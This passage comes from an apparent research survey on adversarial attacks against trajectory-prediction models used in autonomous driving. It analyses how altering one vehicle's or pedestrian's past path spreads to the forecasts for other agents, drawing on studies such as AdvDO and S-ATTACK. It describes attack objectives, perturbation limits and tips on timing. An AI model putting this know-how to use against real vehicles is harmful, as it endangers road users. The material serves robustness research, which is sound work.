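An influence graph can restrict the direction in which a change spreads between forecasts. If M2I treats A as the influencer and B as the reactor, a change in A's predicted future affects B's forecast. If B is the influencer, an attack on A cannot reach B's forecast this way, but it still can through the encoder. M2I predicts which agent is the influencer, so an attack could also reverse the roles.

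A per-agent model can also pass predicted futures between vehicles. The network in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) first decodes trajectories for each vehicle, then sends one round of messages about them between neighbouring vehicles and decodes again. It still outputs a separate distribution for each vehicle, so the form of a network's output does not show which links between vehicles it contains.

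| Model | Interaction encoder | Hidden codes that link agents | Scene scores | Links between predicted futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Yes, within a set distance | No | No | No |
| SIMPL, per-agent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Network by Tolstaya and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, one round of messages |
| Scene Transformer, per-agent loss | Yes | No | No | Yes, by attention within each mode |
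| Scene Transformer, joint loss | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by attention within each mode |
| SIMPL as a CVAE | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AgentFormer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at every time step |
| JFP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through pair penalties |

SHARP also links agents after the encoder, through the interaction block that Prutsch and colleagues added, so a change in one agent's possible futures can alter the final trajectories of all agents.

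### What exact models would do

More routes do not necessarily mean more spread. Suppose that a joint model and a per-agent model are both exact, meaning that they output the true probabilities for any set of histories X. (The map M is the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out.) The joint model's forecast for B alone is the sum over everything that A might do:

P_B(y_B | X) = Σ P(y_A, y_B | X), summed over all y_A

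An exact per-agent model outputs the same P_B(y_B | X) directly. If an attack changes X to X′, both models change their forecast for B from P_B(y_B | X) to P_B(y_B | X′), so the attack affects B's forecast equally in both.

A joint model's forecast for one agent, summed over the other agent's possible futures, depends only on the histories and the map, exactly as in a per-agent model. Shi and colleagues write that in joint prediction, one agent's forecast is also related to the other agent's predicted future, which describes how many joint models compute their forecasts.

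The result requires both models to be exact for the altered histories too, which is a demanding assumption. If an attacker's path is unlike anything in recorded traffic, the data hardly determine the right forecast, and two accurate models can give very different forecasts. The calculation is useful as a baseline because it implies that any difference in the spread to a single agent must come from errors or simplifications in the models.

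The two designs do differ in how much the forecast for the whole scene can shift. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Let P be the joint forecast before the attack and Q the joint forecast after it. Then, for agent B,

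TV(P_B, Q_B) = ½ Σ_{y_B} |Σ_{y_A} (P(y_A, y_B) − Q(y_A, y_B))| ≤ ½ Σ_{y_A, y_B} |P(y_A, y_B) − Q(y_A, y_B)| = TV(P, Q)

The inequality holds because increases and decreases can cancel out in the inner sum. The joint forecast therefore shifts at least as much as any single agent's forecast, and sometimes much more.

Suppose two pedestrians stand at a crosswalk. Before the attack, an exact joint model forecasts that either both will cross or both will wait, each with probability 0.5. After the attack, it forecasts that exactly one will cross, with each equally likely to do so. Each pedestrian's own probability of crossing is 0.5 in both cases, so an exact per-agent model's output does not change. But the total variation distance between the two joint forecasts is 1, the maximum, and the probability that somebody will be on the crosswalk rises from 0.5 to 1.

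Researchers comparing joint and per-agent models need to measure the same quantity in both, such as the forecast for B. If they compared the shift in a joint model's forecast for the whole scene with the shift in a per-agent model's forecast for one agent, they could find a larger effect in the joint model even if both models were exact.

### The two cars after an attack

In the example of the two cars and the gap, car A goes first with probability 0.55 and car B with probability 0.45. Suppose an attacker alters A's history slightly so that A seems to slow down, and a joint model's scores for the two scenes change to 0.45 and 0.55. The most likely scene is now the one in which B goes first and A waits, so the top forecast changes for both cars.

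An exact per-agent model would give the same new probabilities. But suppose a trained per-agent model bases its forecast for B mostly on B's own history. Then A's probability of going falls to 0.45 as before, while B's rises only from 0.45 to 0.47.

| Model | A goes, before and after | B goes, before and after | Top forecasts after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | A waits, B goes |
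| Exact per-agent | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | A waits, B goes |
| Per-agent with a weak link | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.47 | Both wait |

In the per-agent model with a weak link, B's top forecast is still to yield, so the model now forecasts that both cars will yield. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.55 × 0.53 = 0.29, which makes "both wait" the most likely scene. If A actually goes first, this model has one wrong top forecast and the joint model has two, although the joint model's forecasts are consistent with each other.

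The size of the spread to B depends heavily on how one measures it. Suppose that, at the end of the forecast, B is 20 m further along the road if it goes than if it waits:

| Measure of spread to B | Joint model | Per-agent model with a weak link |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability that B goes | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Shift of B's average predicted end position | 2 m | 0.4 m |
| Shift of B's top forecast at the end | 20 m | 0 m |
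| Change in B's minADE | 0 m | 0 m |

The top forecast jumps by 20 m because the two scenes were almost equally likely. If the joint model had initially assigned "A first" a probability of 0.9, the same shift of 0.1 would have left the top forecast unchanged. minADE stays the same in both models because only the scores changed.

A weak link like the one in the example is plausible. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) concluded that existing trajectory predictors did not use interactions on popular benchmarks, though they learned to on datasets with more interaction. If B's own history is nearly always enough to predict B in the training data, using A's history does little to reduce a per-agent model's training error.

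A joint model predicts only a few modes, each a scene with a trajectory for every agent. If an attack makes the model replace one scene with another, all the trajectories in that scene can change, whereas a per-agent model can replace one agent's trajectory without changing the others. Winner-takes-all training makes the effect of an attack harder to predict, because it does not directly control how the modes it leaves uncorrected respond to an altered history.

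### How many agents a change can reach

The cars at the gap are directly linked, but a change might also travel further, from one car to the next. Suppose three cars, A, B and C, drive in a line, and each car's forecast moves by 0.3 of the shift in the forecast for the car ahead. An attack that shifts A's forecast by 1 m then shifts B's by 0.3 m and C's by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 m. A fourth car's forecast would shift by less than 3 cm.

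The effect fades because the coupling is below 1. With a coupling of 1.2, the effect would grow to 1.2 m for B and 1.44 m for C. Links in both directions add feedback. If A also reacted to B with a coupling of 0.3, B's shift would be 0.3/(1 − 0.09), or about 0.33 m. Real networks are nonlinear, so a small alteration may have no effect on C while a slightly larger one changes C's top forecast.

The architecture determines how many links between agents a change can cross. If attention covers only direct neighbours, A's change reaches B after one encoder layer and C after two, so the number of layers limits its reach. With a larger attention radius, the change can reach C without passing through B. Trajectron++ combines the states of an agent's neighbours only once, so only agents within the set distance can directly influence its forecast. In the version of SIMPL that Konstantinidis and colleagues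 describe, attention has no distance limit, so A can affect C directly from the first of four layers. The later layers add indirect paths, such as the one through B, which increase the total effect on C if they shift its forecast in the same direction as the direct path.

JFP's three rounds of message passing can carry a change across up to three connections in the graph. When the graph is a star around the ego vehicle, any two other agents are two connections apart, and a change in one has to pass through the ego vehicle's forecast to reach the other.

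A rollout gives a change another chance to spread at every time step. Cao and colleagues used twelve future steps on nuScenes, so a change could pass along about a dozen cars even if each step linked only direct neighbours. Whether the spread would be noticeable depends on the strength of each link. With a coupling of 0.3, a one-metre change would shrink to less than a millimetre after six links.

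### When consistency corrects a forecast

The same links can also protect a forecast. An attacker alters one history, but the other agents' histories remain correct and may contradict the false one. If B is already accelerating into the gap, a consistent joint forecast is unlikely to have A enter it as well.

Suppose that a model has JFP's structure, that its per-agent network reads only each car's own history, and that its pair penalties rule out "both go" and "both wait". The per-agent probability that car A goes is 0.1 before the attack and 0.6 after it. If B's history gives B a per-agent probability of 0.95 of going, the scene in which only A goes has a weight of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the scene in which only B goes has a weight of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. After rescaling, A goes with a probability of only 0.07. If B's history gives no hint, B's per-agent probability is 0.5, the two weights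 are 0.3 and 0.2, and A goes with a probability of 0.6.

| B's own history | A goes, before and after | B goes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| B is very probably going (0.95) | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.99, 0.93 |
| No hint either way (0.5) | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.40 |

When B's history is clear, consistency almost cancels the attack on A but introduces a small error into the forecast for B. Without pair penalties, the model would give A a probability of 0.6. When B's history is unclear, the attack succeeds fully against A and also lowers B's probability of going from 0.90 to 0.40, although B's history has not changed. Joint consistency can therefore reduce an attack's effect or spread it, depending on which agent's history gives the stronger evidence.

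An attacker who can choose when to act would pick a moment when the other road users have not yet committed to a course. The protection also depends on whether the model has learned which combinations are implausible. This argument is based on the model's structure and on invented numbers. To test it, researchers would have to attack the same network with and without its pair penalties and measure the forecasts for both cars.

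### Measuring influence between agents

Several research groups have measured how strongly one agent's forecast depends on another, mostly to find interesting traffic scenes and without any attack. In conditional behaviour prediction, the model receives a complete future path for one agent as an extra input and forecasts the others on the assumption that the agent will follow it. Tolstaya and colleagues define the influence of a path y_A on B by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

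KL = Σ P(y_B | y_A, X) log [P(y_B | y_A, X) / P(y_B | X)], summed over all y_B

Averaging this over all of A's possible paths gives the mutual information of the two futures, which they use as an interactivity score. For the two cars at the gap, learning that A will go raises the probability that B waits from 0.55 to 1, for a divergence of log(1/0.55), or 0.60. Learning that A will wait gives log(1/0.45), or 0.80. The average is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.69. The maximum for any two-way choice is log 2, which is also about 0.69.

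The training data came from 19 million driving scenarios, with forecasts of up to 15 seconds. In this network, the encoder was a much more effective route for information about another vehicle than the later messages between predicted trajectories. Giving the encoder one vehicle's true future lowered the average error for other vehicles, weighted by the modes' scores, from 3.49 m to 3.14 m. When the true future entered only through the later messages, the error was 3.47 m.

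In another test, the network received all vehicles as input but forecast trajectories for only some of them, so the rest could no longer send messages about their predicted futures. The forecast for the ego vehicle became more accurate, as long as at least the three vehicles with the highest interactivity scores were among those forecast. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the network can then focus on the futures that matter. Links between the predicted futures of barely related vehicles may therefore reduce accuracy as well as giving an attack another way to spread.

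Ettinger and colleagues applied the same measure to the Waymo data. The divergence exceeded 10 for 73% of agent pairs in the set chosen for interactions and for 48% in the standard set.

For simple forecasts, KL divergence can be converted into metres. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) uses the fact that the divergence between two Gaussian forecasts with the same fixed spread depends only on the distance between their mean paths. In the standard formula, each time step contributes d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between the means and σ is the standard deviation. For a forecast of 80 steps with a σ of 1 m, a shift of half a metre at every step gives a divergence of 10. If the model is more confident, σ is smaller and a smaller shift gives the same divergence, so a high value can reflect a confident model as well as a large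 change in the forecast.

These figures show how B's forecast depends on A's future, but an attack changes A's past, so they don't directly measure how far an attack would spread. Either dependence can exist without the other. If A has just braked hard, B will probably brake too, so A's history matters a great deal to B's forecast. But once the model has that history, adding A's exact future may improve the forecast very little. Conversely, the futures of the two cars at the gap depend completely on each other, but a small change in A's history may hardly alter which car goes first.

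A model can also link two agents because they respond to the same cause. Tolstaya and colleagues show two cars in neighbouring lanes that slow down side by side because the traffic light has changed. Their model rated the pair as interacting, since one car's braking does help to forecast the other's, and they acknowledge that it cannot separate correlation from causation. An attack that made one car falsely appear to brake might therefore lead the model to forecast that its neighbour would brake too.

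*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) describes another method, which is to remove an agent from the input and see how the forecasts change. This is closer to an attack because it tests how much the model depends on an agent's past. But deleting a car is a much larger change than moving its track by up to a metre.

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, compared several recent predictors by removing all surrounding agents from the scene. On Waymo data, the minADE of the per-agent models MTR and EDA rose by 28% and 25%. The minADE of BeTop, a joint model, rose by 24%, but they kept both agents of the predicted pair in the scene, so this figure excludes their effect on each other. For two per-agent models on nuScenes, the increases were only 6% and 8%. The models differ in many ways besides their output, and there is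 no sign in these results that the joint model depended more on its surroundings.

They also estimated each agent's contribution with Shapley values, which average the change in error when that agent is added to different subsets of the others. For QEANet, one of the nuScenes models, they repeated the analysis on five networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting points. Which agents improved the forecast varied between the five networks almost as much as it would by chance. A single trained network gave consistent results when they ran it repeatedly. The strength of the link between two cars may therefore depend on the training run, and researchers who attack only one per-agent network and one joint network could mistake this variation for an effect of the design.

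## How far has an attack on one agent spread in experiments?

Few studies report how an attack on one road user affects forecasts for the others. The main exception is AdvDO, in which Cao and colleagues attacked a joint model, AgentFormer, and a per-agent model, Trajectron++, and reported separate errors for the attacked car and for the other road users. Their figures suggest that the average forecast error for the others rose by 0.1 to 0.2 m, compared with more than 6 m for the attacked car. It is unclear from these figures whether the attack spread further in the joint model than in the per-agent one.

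### How AdvDO works and how much it raised the error

The experiment used all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. The models received four positions for each agent, half a second apart, and forecast the next twelve. The attacker had white-box access and could alter the history of one car.

AdvDO changes the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, then computes the resulting positions with a simple vehicle model. Projected gradient descent adjusts these controls over 30 steps to increase the forecast error. The objective penalises paths that stray more than a metre from the original, come close to other road users or exceed the vehicle's physical limits.

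In their appendix, Cao and colleagues define the error that the search tries to increase as

(1/T) Σₜ ‖Yᵗ − Ŷᵗ‖

where Yᵗ contains the true positions of all agents at step t, and Ŷᵗ the forecast ones. The attack therefore aims at everyone's forecast at once, but the formula gives most weight to the largest error. Suppose the forecast is off by 8 m for the attacked car and by 2 m for a neighbour. The combined error is √(8² + 2²), or 8.2 m. Another metre of error for the attacked car raises it to 9.2 m, while another metre for the neighbour raises it only to 8.5 m. An attacker who cared only about the neighbour might achieve more spread than this search does.

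The table gives the errors before and after the attack. The off-road rate is the share of forecasts that leave the drivable area.

| Model | ADE | FDE | Miss rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 → 3.39 m | 3.81 → 5.75 m | 28.2 → 44.0% | 4.7 → 10.4% |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 → 3.81 m | 4.82 → 6.01 m | 35.0 → 49.8% | 7.3 → 13.3% |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 → 3.20 m | 4.10 → 8.56 m | 35.1 → 57.2% | 7.9 → 15.9% |
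| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 → 3.58 m | 5.00 → 9.36 m | 41.1 → 76.8% | 9.6 → 17.8% |

Which model looks more vulnerable depends on the measure. When the models used a map, ADE rose by 85% for AgentFormer and 70% for Trajectron++, but FDE rose by 51% for AgentFormer and 109% for Trajectron++. When Cao and colleagues weighted the errors by how strongly each one affects the ego vehicle's planning, ADE rose by 49% for both models.

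These figures come from the stronger of two versions of the attack, which can change the car's current position and speed as well as its earlier ones. The weaker version must leave the current state unchanged. With a map, the weaker version raised ADE by 0.40 m for AgentFormer and 0.60 m for Trajectron++, compared with 1.56 m and 1.32 m for the stronger one. Much of the damage therefore depends on changing the car's current state.

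### The attacked car and everyone else

Cao and colleagues call their measure for the attacked car "Motion" and their measure for all other agents "Interaction". The next table lists both alongside the errors without an attack, which come from the versions with a map.

| Model | Agents | ADE | FDE | Miss rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | No attack | 1.83 m | 3.81 m | 28.2% | 4.7% |
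| AgentFormer | Attacked car (Motion) | 8.12 m | 12.35 m | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| AgentFormer | All others (Interaction) | 2.03 m | 4.21 m | 30.3% | 5.1% |
| Trajectron++ | No attack | 1.88 m | 4.10 m | 35.1% | 7.9% |
| Trajectron++ | Attacked car (Motion) | 8.75 m | 13.27 m | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Trajectron++ | All others (Interaction) | 1.98 m | 4.68 m | 43.0% | 8.71% |

The Interaction values are almost certainly the prediction errors for the other agents after the attack, measured against the paths those agents really took, because they are close to the errors without an attack on all four measures. The effect of the attack is then the difference between the errors with and without it. The paper describes Interaction as the average change in the predictions for the other agents, which, taken literally, would mean their forecasts moved by about 2 m.

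The paper does not say whether the models in this test had a map. The versions without one fit badly. Their ADE was already 2.20 m for AgentFormer and 2.10 m for Trajectron++ before any attack, so the attack would have had to make the forecasts for everyone else more accurate. Compared with the versions that had a map, the errors for the other agents rose as follows:

| Measure | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
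|---|---|---|
| ADE | 0.20 m (11%) | 0.10 m (5%) |
| FDE | 0.40 m (10%) | 0.58 m (14%) |
| Miss rate | 2.1 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Off-road rate | 0.4 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

The attack spread about twice as far in AgentFormer, the joint model, as in Trajectron++, the per-agent model, when measured by ADE. But it spread almost four times as far in Trajectron++ when measured by miss rate, adding a miss for about one in 13 of the other agents, compared with one in 48 for AgentFormer. FDE and the off-road rate also rose more for Trajectron++.

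The timing of the errors may explain part of this, because errors that build up late barely raise the average but can push the endpoint past the limit for a miss. In Trajectron++, a rise of 0.10 m in ADE over twelve steps adds up to 1.2 m. If ADE and FDE refer to the same predicted path, the last step accounts for 0.58 m of that, or almost half, compared with 0.40 m out of 2.4 m, or a sixth, in AgentFormer.

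By all of these measures, the attack affected other agents much less than the attacked car. The average other agent's ADE rose by about 3% as much as the attacked car's in AgentFormer and 1.5% as much in Trajectron++. For FDE, the figures were about 5% and 6%. In the invented example of cars driving in a line, each forecast moved by 30% of the shift in the one ahead, but that example involved only direct neighbours. The averages here cover every other agent in the scene, including those that don't interact with the attacked car.

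These rises are estimates, because the errors without an attack cover all agents, not only the unattacked ones. Cao and colleagues give no error ranges. Yuan and colleagues reported an ADE of 1.86 m for AgentFormer on the same dataset, 0.03 m more than the 1.83 m here, so a difference of 0.1 m between two models may not be meaningful.

The Motion and Interaction figures also don't match the overall results. If the overall results cover all agents, they should be weighted averages of the two. For AgentFormer, attacked cars would have to make up 22% of the agents to produce the overall ADE of 3.39 m, but 51% to produce the miss rate of 44.0%. For Trajectron++, the shares are 18% and 86%. So the two sets of results probably come from different attacks or different groups of agents. The paper mentions evaluating the effects on the attacked car and on the others separately, which could mean a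 separate attack for each. In that case, the Interaction figures might be closer to the worst an attacker could do.

### What an average can hide

A forecast can shift by much more than its error rises. If it moves from 1 m left of the true path to 1 m right of it, it has shifted by 2 m, but its error is unchanged. For a single forecast, the error can't rise by more than the shift, so the AdvDO figures are a lower limit on the average spread. AdvDO probably also counted only the best of several samples, because its ADE of 1.83 m is very close to Yuan and colleagues' figure, which counts only the best of five. Large changes in the other samples would then not show up in the AdvDO figures.

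However, part of the rise may not be a mistake, because the recording shows only what the other road users did when the car followed its original path. To check how much an attack alters the meaning of a scene, Cao and colleagues estimated how strongly the car's path influences the plans of agents within 5 m. AdvDO changed this influence, but less than the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues did.

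The average also cannot show whether the attack slightly disturbed many forecasts or ruined a few. With ten other agents in a scene, a mean rise of 0.20 m could be 2 m for one of them and nothing for the rest. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a single bad forecast leads to a collision. An adversarial car follows an altered path, and the ego vehicle's model then wrongly forecasts the motion of a different car, which is turning right. The ego vehicle speeds up when it should slow down and hits the turning car.

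This drawing introduces their defence, RobustTraj. AdvDO has a similar one, in which the forecast for another car changes from a right turn to a left turn. Neither paper reports how often an attack causes such an error in the forecast for an unattacked car. The RobustTraj experiments do not report errors for unattacked agents separately, so the example shows only a possible danger.

### Do links between agents explain AgentFormer's errors?

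Cao and colleagues write that the attack caused a larger Motion error in AgentFormer than in Trajectron++. They suggest that AgentFormer may be more vulnerable because it lets the past and future positions of all agents interact directly. They also warn that such designs can make a model easier to attack, even if they help it in normal traffic.

The paper's own table mostly contradicts this observation. After the attack, the attacked car's ADE, FDE and miss rate were all higher in Trajectron++, and only its off-road rate was higher in AgentFormer. The increases over the errors without an attack are more evenly split. The miss rate rose by 29.1 percentage points for AgentFormer and 24.5 for Trajectron++, and the off-road rate also rose more for AgentFormer, but ADE and FDE rose more for Trajectron++.

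The explanation also relies on Motion, which mostly reflects how a car's own history affects its own forecast, a connection every predictor has. If direct links between agents were the cause, the clearest sign would be a larger rise in Interaction, but AgentFormer shows one only in ADE.

Even a consistent difference between the two models would not have isolated the effect of joint prediction, because their encoders and decoders also differ, and Trajectron++ builds vehicle dynamics into its forecasts.

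RobustTraj offers a comparison within one family of models, although its authors made it for another purpose. To save computing time, Cao and colleagues built a smaller AgentFormer with one attention layer instead of two and no map. With alterations of up to 1 m, the best-of-five ADE rose from 2.05 m to 11.53 m for the smaller model and from 1.86 m to 8.57 m for the full one. The smaller network had fewer layers in which agents could influence each other, but it did worse under attack. The missing map may be the reason, so this is weak evidence against the explanation. (The errors are higher than AdvDO's overall figures partly because this attack does not have to respect vehicle dynamics.)

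A proper test would attack one agent in two versions of AgentFormer that differ only in whether one agent's predicted positions can affect another's, and measure how far each other agent's forecast moves.

### Forecasts that collide

*Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) studied pedestrians instead of cars. It attacked six models that exchange information between people by pooling, attention or graphs. The attack, S-ATTACK, alters one pedestrian's history so that this person's forecast position comes within 0.2 m of somebody else's at the same moment. It moves each observed position by at most 0.2 m, less than the average error of current methods for locating people.

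At each step, the search computes the distance between the attacked pedestrian and every neighbour at every future moment:

dⱼ,ₜ = ‖ŷⱼ,ₜ − ŷ₁,ₜ‖

Here pedestrian 1 is the attacked one and j is a neighbour. The search finds the neighbour and moment that make a collision easiest, and puts increasing weight on reducing the distance between the two pedestrians at that moment. On the D-Pool model, random noise produced predicted collisions in 17.6% of cases. Reducing all distances equally raised this to 44.7%, aiming at the closest neighbour and moment raised it to 84.8%, and letting the search choose the target raised it to 88.0%.

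| Model | Collisions without attack | Collisions with attack | Average alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The last two models look more robust, but each had its own data or data preparation, so their figures are not comparable with those of the first four. The experiment does not compare per-agent with joint prediction.

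A high collision rate shows that the forecasts are inconsistent with each other, but it doesn't measure how far the attack has spread. Suppose two pedestrians should pass each other 1 m apart, and the attack moves one forecast 1 m toward the other. If the model doesn't change the second forecast in response, the two collide even though the attack hasn't spread. If the second forecast moves out of the way, the attack has spread but there is no collision. A model that accounts well for interactions between agents could therefore have more spread and fewer predicted collisions.

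Saadatnejad and colleagues found signs of such evasive reactions. In one scene, Social-Attention and D-Pool changed their forecasts to avoid the collision, while Social-LSTM did not. In another test, the search for an alteration treated the neighbours' forecasts as fixed. The alteration it found failed to cause a collision, because the model changed those forecasts when it ran in full. A search that took these reactions into account had succeeded in the same scene. The reactions offer some protection, but an attacker who can compute them can plan around them.

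Another of their examples shows spread more clearly. They altered the history of a pedestrian, C, and the model predicted a collision between two others, A and B. The histories of A and B were unchanged, so the whole effect must have passed between agents inside the model. They left attacks of this kind to future work and gave no success rate. The example shows that a small alteration can make the forecasts for two unattacked people contradict each other, but it doesn't show that this is common.

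S-ATTACK also supports AdvDO's finding about the car's current state. Noise in the last observed position changed the forecasts most, and the search tended to make its largest alterations in the last few positions.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Cao and colleagues measured how well an attack transfers to a new model by dividing the percentage increase in error on that model by the increase on the model the attack was designed for. If an attack raises the error by 80% on the original model and 60% on the new one, the transfer rate is 75%. The rate was at least 77% between versions of the same model with and without a map. Attacks also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++, so an attacker does not need to know whether the ego vehicle uses a joint or a per-agent model.

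S-ATTACK's alterations transferred less evenly between models. Saadatnejad and colleagues tested every pairing of the first four pedestrian models. Alterations designed for Social-LSTM caused collisions in 88.4% of cases on D-Pool but only 40.8% on Social-GAN. The rates for the other pairings fell between these two.

They also tried the same alterations on Social Forces, an older, non-neural model in which a fixed rule pushes pedestrians apart. At most 1.3% of its forecasts collided. This shows that an explicit rule can keep forecasts consistent under attack, though the model is less accurate in normal conditions. The attack may still have spread, since the rule changes one person's forecast in response to another's movement.

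Neither study tested whether an attack that affects the forecasts for neighbouring cars in one model also does so in another. An alteration might distort both models' forecasts for the attacked car but only one model's forecasts for its neighbours.

### Newer attacks

The newer attacks by Schumann and colleagues and Li and colleagues still focus on the forecast for the attacked agent. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv, two of them limited to papers from 2025 onwards, found no paper that attacks a joint predictor and reports errors for unattacked agents. The searches covered joint models, query-based models (in which learned vectors collect information about possible futures by attention) and the spread of attacks to neighbouring agents. They did not cover end-to-end driving systems, which use one network to turn sensor data into a driving path, so such a study may exist.

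Software for a better comparison is already available. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) present a platform that trains and tests predictors under the same conditions. It includes Trajectron++ and the single-agent model Wayformer, as well as AgentFormer, AutoBot, FJMP and ADAPT, which they class as joint models for whole scenes. It also includes two types of attack, one that alters positions and one that alters a vehicle's controls, as AdvDO does. Both alter the history of the vehicle whose path the model is predicting, so a test of spread would also have to record the forecasts for the other agents.

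## How much of that damage could a real vehicle cause?

A real vehicle could cause some of the damage reported for the early attacks, but how much varies widely with the model and the traffic. When Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) let an attack move a car's past positions freely by up to 0.9 m, the average error of Trajectron++ rose to 4.0 m. The error was only 0.25 m when they restricted the attack to paths that a car can drive and that still lead to the recorded manoeuvre. In a later test on roundabout traffic, a similarly restricted attack raised the average error to 5 m.

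The early figures can overstate the danger because the altered positions may imply accelerations that no car can reach. Researchers also score forecasts against the recorded future, which may be impossible after the altered past. A similar problem makes it hard to tell whether a changed forecast for another road user is wrong.

### Impossible accelerations

Even a small shift in one position can imply a large acceleration. Suppose a car drives at constant speed, the recording contains its position every 0.1 seconds, and an attack moves one of those positions forward by 10 cm. The car seems to drive 1 m/s too fast just before that position and 1 m/s too slowly just after it. Its apparent speed drops by 2 m/s within 0.1 seconds, which means braking at 20 m/s². With a position every 0.5 seconds, as in the nuScenes experiments, the same shift implies only 0.8 m/s².

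Schumann and colleagues used left turns from the L-GAP dataset, with ten positions per second. They gave Trajectron++ 1.2 seconds of history, and it sampled 100 possible paths for the next 1.2 seconds. Besides altering positions directly, they tested the search attack by Zhang and colleagues and two attacks that alter the car's control inputs.

Like AdvDO, the control-input attacks change the car's acceleration a and the curvature κ of its path (the inverse of the turning radius), here by up to 2 m/s² and 0.05 per metre. The vehicle model then computes the new speed v and heading θ:

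v₍ₜ₊₁₎ = vₜ + aₜ Δt

θ₍ₜ₊₁₎ = θₜ + vₜ κₜ Δt

At each step, the car moves by v₍ₜ₊₁₎ Δt in the direction θ₍ₜ₊₁₎. To keep the car near its original path, the search adds a penalty of −ln(0.9 − d), where d is the distance in metres from the original position. The penalty grows without limit as d approaches 0.9.

The stricter version also plans the car's altered future trajectory and keeps it within 0.9 m of the recorded path. The car may run ahead of or behind the recording, but it still has to make the turn. The table shows averages for attacks that try to maximise ADE while keeping each past position close to the one recorded at that moment.

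| What the attack alters | ADE | Mean acceleration | Largest shift of a past position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | – |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Positions, search attack | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Control inputs | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Control inputs, with a limit on the future | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

An average acceleration of 53 m/s² is more than five times that of gravity, and the altered positions also imply turns with a radius of less than 5 cm. Schumann and colleagues argue that errors on such inputs reveal little about a model's robustness, because the inputs lie far outside both the training data and what is physically possible.

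However, a drivable path can cause an error larger than 0.250 m. Under the same limits, an attack that tried to maximise FDE instead of ADE produced an ADE of 0.581 m, about five times the error without an attack, so the search for the highest ADE had missed much stronger attacks. Schumann and colleagues point out that the FDE search maximises only the error at the last step, where it is usually largest, while the ADE search averages over all steps.

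### A future the car can no longer reach

Suppose the oncoming car at the intersection turns left in the recording. An attack alters the car's history so that it appears to be going too fast to turn, and the model forecasts that it will go straight. This forecast counts as a large error when compared with the recording. But a car that had actually driven the altered path would have had to go straight, so the forecast would be correct.

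Less drastic changes have the same effect. Suppose the attacker brakes 1.5 m/s² harder than in the recording during the last second of the history, which is within the limits for control inputs. The car ends up 0.75 m behind its recorded position and 1.5 m/s slower. If it stays 1.5 m/s slower, it will be 2.55 m behind after another 1.2 seconds, and about 1.7 m behind on average. A model that forecast this path exactly would therefore have an ADE of 1.7 m against the recording. This is more than the 1.030 m in the table, so we cannot tell how much of the error in the table is the model's mistake. An exact forecast would have an ADE of 5.6 m over the six seconds that models forecast on nuScenes.

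The limit on the future largely removes this problem, but it also weakens the attack, cutting the largest shift of a past position from 0.84 m to 0.15 m. The error fell from 1.030 m to 0.250 m, and the experiment does not show how much of that drop comes from each effect. Schumann and colleagues also score the forecast against the recorded path, which may differ from the altered future, so some of the remaining error may come from forecasting the altered future correctly.

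The weaker version of AdvDO avoids most of the problem differently, by leaving the car's current state unchanged. The car can therefore still follow its recorded future, which makes the rise in error easier to interpret than the stronger version's.

### How attacks check that a car could drive the path

| Attack | Limits on the altered history | Link to the recorded future |
|---|---|---|
| Search attack | Speed, acceleration and its rate of change stay within the usual range of the dataset | The same limits apply across the join |
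| AdvDO | A vehicle model with fixed physical limits | Only the weaker version keeps the current state |
| SA-Attack | A simulated car steers along the path | The path ends at the next recorded position |
| DTP-Attack | None during the search, then a check with SA-Attack's vehicle model | No separate condition |
| Schumann and colleagues | Limits on changes to acceleration and curvature | The altered future stays near the recorded path |

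In the search attack, Zhang and colleagues limit each quantity to within three standard deviations of its mean in the test data. If any step breaks a limit, they shrink the whole alteration until every step passes. They also check three recorded positions before and after the altered part, although Schumann and colleagues describe the attack as applying limits only to the past.

These limits are set from the data, so extreme values in a dataset can make them too loose. Cao and colleagues note that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². A range of three standard deviations should exclude the most extreme values, but 9% to 14% of the search attack's paths still exceeded realistic limits on curvature. L-GAP contains several collisions with extreme accelerations, which Schumann and colleagues think made the limits too loose in their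 test.

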